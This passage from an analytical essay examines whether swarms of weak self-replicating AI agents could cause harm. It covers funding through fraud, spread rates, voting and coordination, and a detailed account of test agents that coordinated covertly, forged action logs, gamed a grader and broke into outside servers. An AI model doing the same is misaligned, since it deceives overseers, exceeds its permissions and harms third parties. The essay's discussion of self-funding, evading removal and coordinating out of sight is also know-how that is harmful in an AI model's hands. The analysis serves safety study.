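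The essay argues that these agents are unlikely to be an existential or even a truly catastrophic threat. The closest comparison is with computer viruses, which cost a great deal of money and damage trust but don't endanger civilisation. The likely harms are fraud, spam and wasted computing. The essay also argues that copying text files takes much less sophistication than copying weights, so the first agents to do it will be less dangerous. It considers a model able to copy its own weights advanced enough for a takeover to be a real risk.

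Palisade's experiments seem to weaken that last point, because a model with 27 billion parameters can copy its own weights but is far from capable of a takeover. The point holds better for the strongest commercial models, whose weights are huge and well guarded. The comparison with viruses still holds, since neither kind of copying gives an agent new abilities.

The agents might change over time, because they can edit their own files and the versions that spread best will become the most common, even if nobody intended them to spread. This selection could make a population better at surviving without making the underlying model more intelligent. The author therefore expects the agents to be much easier to suppress before they have spread far.

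### Earning and stealing money

An agent with money can rent computers instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100 chip, which is enough to run their 27-billion-parameter model, at $1 to $2 an hour. An agent with its own chip would therefore need to earn about $36 a day. Several copies can share a chip, which lowers the amount each must earn.

People have already set agents to work on prediction markets, small freelance jobs, new cryptocurrency tokens and applications for ordinary jobs. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, though hype makes the results hard to judge. Agents might also ask for donations. An agent could also sell the use of its computing power on a freelancing site, or steal people's access to commercial AI services and run at their expense, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication'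 is only months away, Anthropic says*.

Small differences in income have a large effect on growth. Suppose that an agent costs $36 a day to run and that a new copy needs a week's rent, $252, before it starts to earn. An agent that makes $40 a day saves $4 and can pay for a copy every 63 days. An agent that makes $72 a day can pay for one every week. An agent that makes $35 a day loses $1 a day and eventually runs out of money.

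Weak agents face a particular difficulty in honest work because anyone can legally run the same model, or a better one, to do the same job. Competition would tend to push pay down towards the cost of computing, leaving a rogue agent little to save. Prices for a given level of ability also keep falling, so pay for the same work will fall too. Crime, as in METR's example, is more promising because legal competitors stay out of it and fraud needs to succeed only occasionally across many attempts.

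The $200 million a year in METR's estimate would rent between 11,000 and 23,000 A100s around the clock, roughly enough to run tens of thousands of agents with a few copies on each chip. A population of millions would need far more money or models that are much cheaper to run. It would also need new victims, because agents that target the same companies take income from one another, and banks tighten their checks as losses rise.

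Governments could try to stop agents from renting computers. For agents that run on large models, this would mean checking everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s or the equivalent, and people disagree about whether that is practical. These checks would do little against agents that run on one older chip.

### How fast a population could grow

A simple model shows what matters most. Let N0 be the number of copies at the start, b the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d the rate at which people remove them. After t days the number of copies is

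N(t) = N0·e^((b−d)t)

A population that doubles every day has a b of about 0.69. If it starts with one copy and nobody removes any, it passes a million in 20 days. But even a population that copies quickly dies out if d is larger than b, no matter how many copies it began with.

Past infections give some idea of d. Mirai was earlier malware that took over home routers and cameras to form a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller. NDTV reports that 92% of the infections were gone in 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected homes and notified the customers, and 74% were gone when they did not notify customers. These correspond to a d of about 0.18 and 0.10 per day.

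The higher removal rate does little to slow a population that doubles daily, delaying the millionth copy from day 20 to day 27. But Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to double only every few days, and removal has a much larger effect at that speed. A population that would double every three days without removals would need about nine months to reach a million copies, and one that would take four days or longer to double would shrink. At the lower removal rate, a population would shrink only if its doubling time were longer than about seven days.

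Removal could be less effective than these figures suggest. People have to notice the copies before they can remove them, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the copies doubled daily, one would become about a thousand in that time. Removal may also be temporary. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized the servers of a botnet called Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

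A copy that needs many devices is fragile. Suppose one copy occupies 15 TV boxes and stops if it loses any of them. If people clean each box at a rate of 0.18 per day, the copy loses a box at a rate of 15 × 0.18 = 2.7 per day and survives for about nine hours on average. To last longer, it would need spare boxes or a way to replace lost ones quickly, and the spares would reduce the number of copies the same devices could support.

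### The ceiling

Exponential growth also ends when the copies run out of suitable machines. If there is room for K copies, a standard way to include the limit is

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

Growth slows as the free machines become scarce, and the population settles at K(1 − d/b), provided b is larger than d.

The size of a real botnet gives a rough value for K. In 2025, Kimwolf infected unofficial Android TV boxes, which its operators used to overload websites and relay other people's traffic. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* put the number of infected devices at 1.8 million, and Krebs on Security (2026) put it at more than two million by January 2026. If a replicator captured 1.8 million boxes and needed 15 for each copy, K would be 120,000. With no removals, a population that started with one copy and initially doubled daily would reach about 63,000 on day 17 and 108,000 on day 20, when the simple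 formula gives a million. With a removal rate of 0.18, it would settle at about 89,000. At the same removal rate, a population that initially doubled every three days would settle at about 26,000.

Even the full 120,000 copies would get little done. At 0.39 tokens per second each, they would produce about 47,000 tokens per second in total, which fewer than a thousand copies running at 50 tokens per second could match. Gemma4-26B-A4B uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of two operations per parameter, a few H100s could match the output of all 1.8 million boxes. Better software would probably speed up the boxes, and TechRadar mentions newer cameras and conference equipment with built-in chips for running small models. But these copies would still be far better at surviving than at thinking, and they couldn't do physical work.

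In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the Anthropic researchers compare such a population to a "digital slime mold". They also consider a model that rapidly breaks into data centres and one that defrauds people of computing credits. Either would have far more computing power per copy than a population running on televisions. Breaking into data centres takes more skill and draws more attention, because the owners of expensive chips tend to notice unauthorised use. Stolen credits would last only until the provider closed the account.

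## What a group of weak agents can do that one cannot

The worm that Guan and colleagues built took over difficult machines by attacking them again and again. Repetition is the simplest way for numbers to make up for a lack of skill. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 99% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. Five hundred copies that try once each do as well as one copy that tries 500 times, and they finish sooner.

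But attempts by the same model are rarely independent, and GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time. If an agent opens 1% of the locks it tries because it knows how to open one lock in a hundred, it will fail to open any of the others even after 500 attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the formula always overestimates success when attempts are correlated in this way. As the number of attempts grows, the share of problems solved approaches 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share that the model never solves.

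Newer models have such gaps too. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 29 game tasks on its first try, 17 within two tries and 18 within three. If each try had succeeded independently at the first-try rate, three tries would have completed about 22. The sample is small, but a fourth or fifth try would probably have added little.

### Recognising success

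The group also has to know which attempt worked. This is easy with a password, which either opens the account or doesn't, but much harder with an untested plan or design. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measured producing a right answer and choosing it separately. When the system drew 16 answers to each hard problem instead of 8, the chance that at least one was right rose from 60% to 69%, but the answer it finally chose was right 38% of the time in both cases. The general reason, according to *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), is that extra samples make a good candidate more likely to turn up but give no information about which candidate it is.

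A checker can supply that information, but few checkers are perfect. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts by mistake. If it accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression, so more copies cannot increase the share of accepted answers that are right. If f is 1%, that share is 99% for an agent that is right half the time, but about 50% for an agent that is right 1% of the time. Weaker agents therefore need better checkers. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Stroebl and colleagues found in 2024 that false positives limit what repeated attempts at programming tasks can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

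The same expression applies if f is now the chance that a failed attempt alerts someone who stops the whole campaign. If p and f are both 1%, agents that try one after another have only about a 50% chance of succeeding before they are stopped, however many copies there are. They could avoid this limit by all trying at once, before anyone can react, but then they would have to coordinate.

### Long chains of steps

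A plan of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, has a 37% chance of working. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, so repeating the entire plan until it works would take about 23,000 attempts on average. Checking each step before taking the next one, and repeating it if it failed, would take far less work.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier research had found that models working alone mostly fail beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues' system worked as follows:

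1. Each agent makes a single move. It sees the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. Several agents answer the same step independently. The system accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other.
3. The system discards any reply that is in the wrong format or runs past 750 tokens, because these are signs that the model has become confused.

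The voting works like a random walk. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, so each vote either raises the right answer's lead by one, with probability p, or lowers it by one. The right answer gets k votes ahead before its rival does with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99% and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. The 1,000-step plan that had almost no chance now succeeds 99.9% of the time. With k at 4, even a million-step plan succeeds about 99% of the time. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long plans need few extra votes per step.

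Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes. The system got all 1,048,575 moves right. More advanced models made mistakes on single steps about as often and would have cost thousands of dollars more. The result is the best evidence so far that many weak agents can finish a job at which one agent, even a much stronger one, would almost certainly fail.

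By the same formula, even agents that were right only 60% of the time on each move would have a 95% chance of finishing the puzzle if they required a lead of 42 votes, which would take about 210 votes per move. But every step has to be easy enough that the agents give the right answer more often than any wrong one. If a wrong answer is more common, extra votes make the group more likely to choose it.

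The puzzle was close to ideal for this method. The agents had the winning strategy in their instructions, every step was of the same kind, the whole position was visible, and the puzzle didn't change while they voted. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (following it), and the puzzle tested only execution. In preliminary experiments, they also had agents break up a task themselves, with promising results on multiplying long numbers. By contrast, nobody has a tested plan for killing everyone, and many of the steps would be new, hard to check, and open to interference by people.

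Meyerson and colleagues think that dividing work so finely could make AI safer, because an agent that sees only one small step has less opportunity to collude. If agents with a harmful aim divided their work this way, they would need a planner to hold the whole plan and decide the steps, and that planner couldn't be as limited as the workers.

### Shared mistakes

Voting is powerful when each voter errs for its own reasons. Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two voters, n voters carry about as much information as

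n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. A million copies with a correlation of 0.1 count as ten independent voters. A thousand copies already count as 9.9, so the other 999,000 add almost nothing.

This formula measures how steady the vote is, which isn't quite the same as how often it is right. *Odds Law* (2026) explains the difference for questions with two possible answers. If shared influences never push a voter's chance of being right below one half, a big enough committee still gets almost everything right, and correlation only increases the number of voters it needs. If they do push it below one half on some question, adding more copies can't make the committee reliable on that question.

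Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent voters, and no number of similar models would count as more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, the same as its best member, while independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent.

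A majority vote can also overrule a model that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the benchmark's legal questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Those groups mixed different models. Repeated runs of one model can be almost identical. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models voted on people's behalf, Anthropic's Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people it represented, and five runs were no more accurate than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. A mixed group of weak models might therefore gain slightly more from voting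 than a mixed group of strong ones, though it would also have more mistakes to correct.

Letting the agents talk can make them even more alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of up to 30 copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies gave hardly more variety of answers than one. On mathematics problems, 30 copies that could not see one another's answers gave about as much variety as six independent agents, and debate cut this to fewer than two. If the trend without debate held far beyond 30 agents, which nobody has tested, a million copies would give about as much variety as 80 independent agents. Of the remedies tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on variety.

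Copies of one small model completed a million-step puzzle perfectly by voting, probably because the model's errors in the puzzle were mostly random slips. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Voting corrects a slip because other copies will probably avoid it, but it does little to correct a misconception that comes from the weights, since every copy has it.

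### Which jobs gain from a team

Agents can also divide the work, but whether that helps depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and roughly equal computing budgets for teams and single agents. In some teams the members worked separately, in others they talked to one another, and in others a lead agent directed them. The table shows the range of scores across the four kinds of team, relative to the single agent's score.

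| Type of work | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average over all of them was −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while a second followed the news and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

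Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Weaker agents have more room to improve, but a team helps them only if the job can also be divided into parts. Single agents succeeded less than 45% of the time at web searches and command-line tasks, yet teams gained at most 9% there. The teams had no more than four members, so these results provide little direct evidence about teams of thousands.

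Other comparisons often overstate the advantage of teams by testing several agents against one agent that answers only once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine studies for this problem. Of 123 comparisons in which the team beat a single answer, 53 became a tie or a loss when the single agent could answer several times and take a vote. On average, teams scored about four percentage points lower than single agents that voted this way or had a matched budget. In one of the studies, a model was right 67.0% of the time alone, 74.7% with a vote among five answers, and 71.5% when five copies debated.

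A theorem in *PACE* helps explain this. If all the agents have the same information, their messages cannot add any information about the right answer, although the extra thinking may still be useful. Teams should therefore gain most when their members have different information. Agents spread across many companies' networks would differ far more in what they see than 30 copies reading the same exam question.

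Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also models how discussion affects accuracy. Let a be the chance per round that a wrong agent changes to the right answer, and b the chance that a right agent changes to a wrong one. If these chances stay constant, the share of agents that are right moves towards a/(a + b). With a at 20% and b at 10%, that share is 67%, so discussion improves a group that starts at 40% and worsens one that starts at 80%. Discussion can therefore help weak agents, but only up to a limit that depends on how well they recognise a good argument.

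Some results are more favorable to teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that, with equal computing, debate raised accuracy by 1.3% over a simple vote, and a layered scheme in which models build on one another's proposals raised it by 2.7%. It also found that a larger model can make better use of computing than a small one run many times. A group with a fixed stock of chips might therefore do better with fewer, more capable agents.

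Teams have a clearer advantage when a machine can check each piece of work. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote programs and proofs that the programs were correct, divided each proof into smaller goals, and shared their progress. Giving one such team more computing worked better than starting a second, independent team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked in sequence, this advantage ended after about 22 calls.

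Communication also limits the size of a group. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, the total reading grows with the square of the number of agents, so a million agents would have to read about a trillion messages in each round. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this quadratic growth in practice. Performance rose with the number of agents and then fell, and one model's accuracy on logic problems dropped by 27% as its team grew from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that software development teams used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Large human organisations cope by having most people report to one manager, and agents could do the same, but some information would be lost as each layer of managers summarised what it heard.

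This loss is at the centre of a dispute about whether agent teams are worth building. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes both sides. Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent uses information more efficiently, because a summary can lose information but never add any. Tang and colleagues prove, in their own model, that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* reconciles them by comparing two effects. An agent that works alone becomes less reliable as its record of past work grows, while a fresh agent avoids that problem but lacks whatever the handover left out. If the first effect eventually outweighs the second by enough, splitting the job works better beyond a certain length. A long campaign would probably pass that length, provided that its state could fit into a short handover, as the position of 20 disks can. The state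 of a conspiracy might not fit.

### Work that has to happen in order

In the million-step puzzle, voting by extra agents made each move more reliable, but the moves still had to be made one at a time. Each move starts from the position the previous move left, so a second group of agents cannot begin the second half while the first group does the first. At one second per move, the puzzle's more than one million moves take 12 days, regardless of the number of agents.

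Computer scientists use Amdahl's law for jobs that are partly divisible. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in order and N agents share the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s, the share of the work that must be done in sequence, is 1%, a million agents finish about 100 times as fast as one, and a thousand agents are already 91 times as fast. Time spent waiting for a crop to grow or a machine to arrive counts toward s, because a larger group waits just as long.

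A group of weak agents can finish a task slowly, but it can't finish one with a step that requires an idea none of them can have. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines mathematics problems graded by difficulty. If several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem, humanity as a whole can't solve one either. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would have done something that all of humanity together could not.

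A problem takes less skill to solve once someone has invented a method for it. Inventing calculus took exceptional people, but an average student who has learned it can solve problems that would have defeated nearly every mathematician of the ancient world. How far weak agents can get therefore depends on how much of the difficult thinking others have already done and written down.

### Individual brains and accumulated knowledge

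Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, bases a broader argument on that dependence. She disputes the common claim that humans dominate other species because each of us is so intelligent. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics and drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because earlier people passed on what they discovered, and because he can trade and communicate with millions of others.

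Grace uses this argument to question whether one AI slightly cleverer than a person could overpower humanity. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. But the argument also makes large groups of ordinary minds look more dangerous, and Grace accepts that AIs that together surpass a large number of people could make great progress. She guesses that AIs would be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

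The Manhattan Project is evidence both for and against the idea that numbers can make up for limited ability. Many of its workers ran uranium-separation machines without knowing what the uranium was for. They resembled Meyerson and colleagues' agents, each competent at one narrow task within a plan that somebody else had made. But a hundred thousand more machine operators could not have replaced the physicists who designed the bomb.

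Critics of Grace's view reply that many other animals are social, but none has built anything like a civilisation. Ants divide their labour in colonies of up to millions, and chimpanzees cooperate and learn from one another, so the difference seems to lie in the individuals. Technology advanced rapidly once humans appeared, which suggests that something about human brains made it possible to accumulate technology. Some anthropologists answer that culture came first and favoured bigger brains and better learners, which in turn improved the culture.

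Whichever of these came first, knowledge accumulates only if individuals are good enough at learning from others and at keeping what works, so this kind of cooperation requires a minimum level of ability that ants lack. Language models have partly bypassed this requirement because their training gave them a large part of human culture. Even a weak model can describe technology that Alice could never have imagined, so comparing weak AIs to ants underrates them. They may still lack the knowledge that people pass on by working side by side, or that exists only in the design of a factory. Bob's power also depends on other people's willingness to sell him things, and they might refuse to sell to an AI.

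There is little evidence on whether groups of agents can add to the knowledge they inherit. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of one to seven agents a memory of their earlier work and set them 16 research tasks in sequence. Teams of every size improved with experience. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task, so a good memory helped more than two extra members. But 16 tasks is a very short history, and sharing a memory becomes riskier as the population grows, because one false entry can mislead every copy that reads it, and those copies will then agree on the mistake.

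## Whether many copies would act together

A million agents that each pursue a different goal may do less harm than a thousand that cooperate. How much a large population matters therefore depends on whether its members would cooperate without a person organising them.

Copies of one model can coordinate more easily than human conspirators because training gave them all the same habits and inclinations. Each can predict the others fairly well from what it would do in their place. Suppose that an action works only if 100 agents all take part, and that each has a 90% chance of joining. If they decide independently, all 100 will join about once in 38,000 tries. If they all decide the same way for the same reasons, all 100 will join 90% of the time. The same similarity makes a majority vote among copies less reliable, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

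Copies with the same weights may still have different goals. They share a goal if each aims to stop their developer from retraining the model. But if each aims to pass its own test, their goals differ, and they have a reason to cooperate only while it helps them pass.

Copies receive different instructions and see different information. One might guard a bank's network while another tries to break into it. Copies outside human control would compete for the same computers and fraud victims. Their similarity also helps investigators, because anyone who catches one copy can run it again and learn how the rest will probably behave. If the copies communicate through a shared channel, one copy's records can lead investigators to all of them.

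### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

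The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they all installed software through the same internal service, and found they could leave messages there for one another.

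Agents had first done this in May, during training, when one left a note asking for a file it needed. On 4 July their heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. The next evening, an agent posted a request for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use.

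They were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the test's published description and believed the grader would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones. Others falsified records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain at least one forgery. These forgeries were apparently all small trials.

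The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they copied four private code repositories and gained administrator control of one group of machines.

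All this effort, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, was based on a shared mistake. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had calculated.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them but don't know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concludes from OpenAI's report that these agents included copies of a newer, more capable model, which had found the old message board and continued the earlier agents' work. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests, 68 days after the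 first note asking for a file.

OpenAI then spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million. The company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

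### How well the agents worked together

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the second agent began to assign work to others. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the second agent.

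Wijk and colleagues often saw the agents understand one another's messages even when these looked too short to make sense without more context, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents also had the same ideas independently. For example, two of them invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing of the first. This is some evidence that copies can predict one another, although training may also have taught them similar ways of writing notes.

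The agents developed rules for shared work, such as naming an owner for each job and letting others order a halt or veto a plan. The rules worked only some of the time. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but fewer than 1% of the messages were signed.

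Until then, agents had little protection against false orders. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to attack Hugging Face because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Such trust makes a group easy to assemble, but it would also let defenders mislead the group if they found the channel it uses to communicate.

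Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. That figure is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, since most of them never used the board.

### Why they cooperated

A general way to fool the grader would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so an agent that helped the group was usually serving its own aim too. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and only 21 as mentioning help for other agents or the group. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully, but the gap is large.

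Some agents did act against their own interests. Organisers looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing. Several agreed, and some of their runs ended early. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), the investigator Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used, writes that she was surprised by this altruism and by how little the agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

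The sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of the volunteers thought the grader would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag. Patel points out that at least one agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget and did so only after deciding the benefit to others was greater. Another agent, which had invented one of the risky experiments, decided against the most ambitious version because that version might spoil the agent's own result. Nobody knows how long the cooperation would have lasted if only one agent could pass.

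Shared weights can't fully explain the cooperation, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined too, and they were copies of a different model. OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams, and it thinks this habit spread to situations where the agents were meant to work alone. This kind of communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Copies of a model without that training might cooperate less.

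Instructions and supporting software also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models tried to break into its infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Because copies with the same weights can behave very differently, a population spread across many companies and jobs would probably be harder to unite than 1,200 agents taking the same test.

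### Whether one agent exposes the rest

Once OpenAI knew where the board was, a simple text search for its location found 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used it. The shared channel therefore exposed nearly the whole group, but only after people understood what they had found.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of the agents' communication well before the crash in July. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the software service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The managers who handled the July crash didn't realise how extensive the communication was. This group of agents survived early detection because the organisation failed to act on it, and a more alert organisation might have acted.

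None of the 1,200 agents warned a person. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it, some of which decided that it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. If we treat the agents as independent, this result is still consistent with a true rate of about one informer in 400, or 2,500 among a million similar agents. Copies are not independent, though, so the real number could be zero or very large.

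### One program, run many times

Critics object to describing the agents as a crowd of conspirators. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* argues that they were essentially one model run 1,200 times, so their similar approaches are unsurprising. It blames OpenAI for removing the safeguards, setting impossible tasks and leaving a route to the internet. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* adds that the excited language in the agents' reasoning doesn't prove that they were excited.

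These are good reasons to hold OpenAI responsible and to be careful about attributing feelings to the agents, but they don't make a large population of copies safer. If one program tends to respond to a problem in the same way wherever it runs, many copies could do the same harmful thing without persuading one another. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger similarly compares the agents to a bee colony that might be better seen as a single mind. The quarrels and refusals on the board suggest the agents were less united than that.

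The journalist Mathew Ingram contrasts the incident with Moltbook, a discussion board for AI agents, which he calls a "pseudo-AI social-media sideshow". People could tell their Moltbook agents what to post, so apparent cooperation among the agents could have been cooperation among their owners. At OpenAI, people set the tasks, but agents created the board and chose Hugging Face as a target. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems also left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, and researchers found at least ten more websites that OpenAI agents had used in this way.

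The incident is still weak evidence about unintelligent agents. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, unusually persistent, and able to find previously unknown security flaws. The agents that drove the attack also used an exceptional amount of computing power to reason. Posting a request on a board is much easier than breaking into a company, so weaker models might manage the communication but not the attack. They would also be more likely to misread instructions or lose track of who was doing what. A test with weaker models would have to measure whether their cooperation lasted for several days.

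### Amodei's warning

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a more capable group of this kind might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He described a persistent botnet that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. Amodei accepted that the Hugging Face incident had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He used the incident to argue that developers should slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed.

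Even $900 billion is less than the trillion dollars of damage in one of Carlsmith's premises, and that much damage is still far short of extinction. Losing control of the internet would also kill people if hospitals, payments and food deliveries failed, and it could become a catastrophe if the failures lasted. But people lived without the internet until a few decades ago, and a botnet has no direct way to kill those who survive losing it. Amodei warns of severe disruption, and of worse if capabilities keep growing.

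Three days after the essay, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts doubted even a takeover of the internet was feasible. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University argued that the internet's variety protects it, since its millions of routers come from different makers and run different software. John Thickstun of Cornell University said that agents would need an enormous amount of computing power, which they could hardly get without human help. Moshe Vardi of Rice University replied that an attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet.

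Anthropic's October experiments on self-copying partly answered the objection about computing power by showing that models could run on cheap household devices, though very slowly. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the experiments, as Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely models are to spread this way, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

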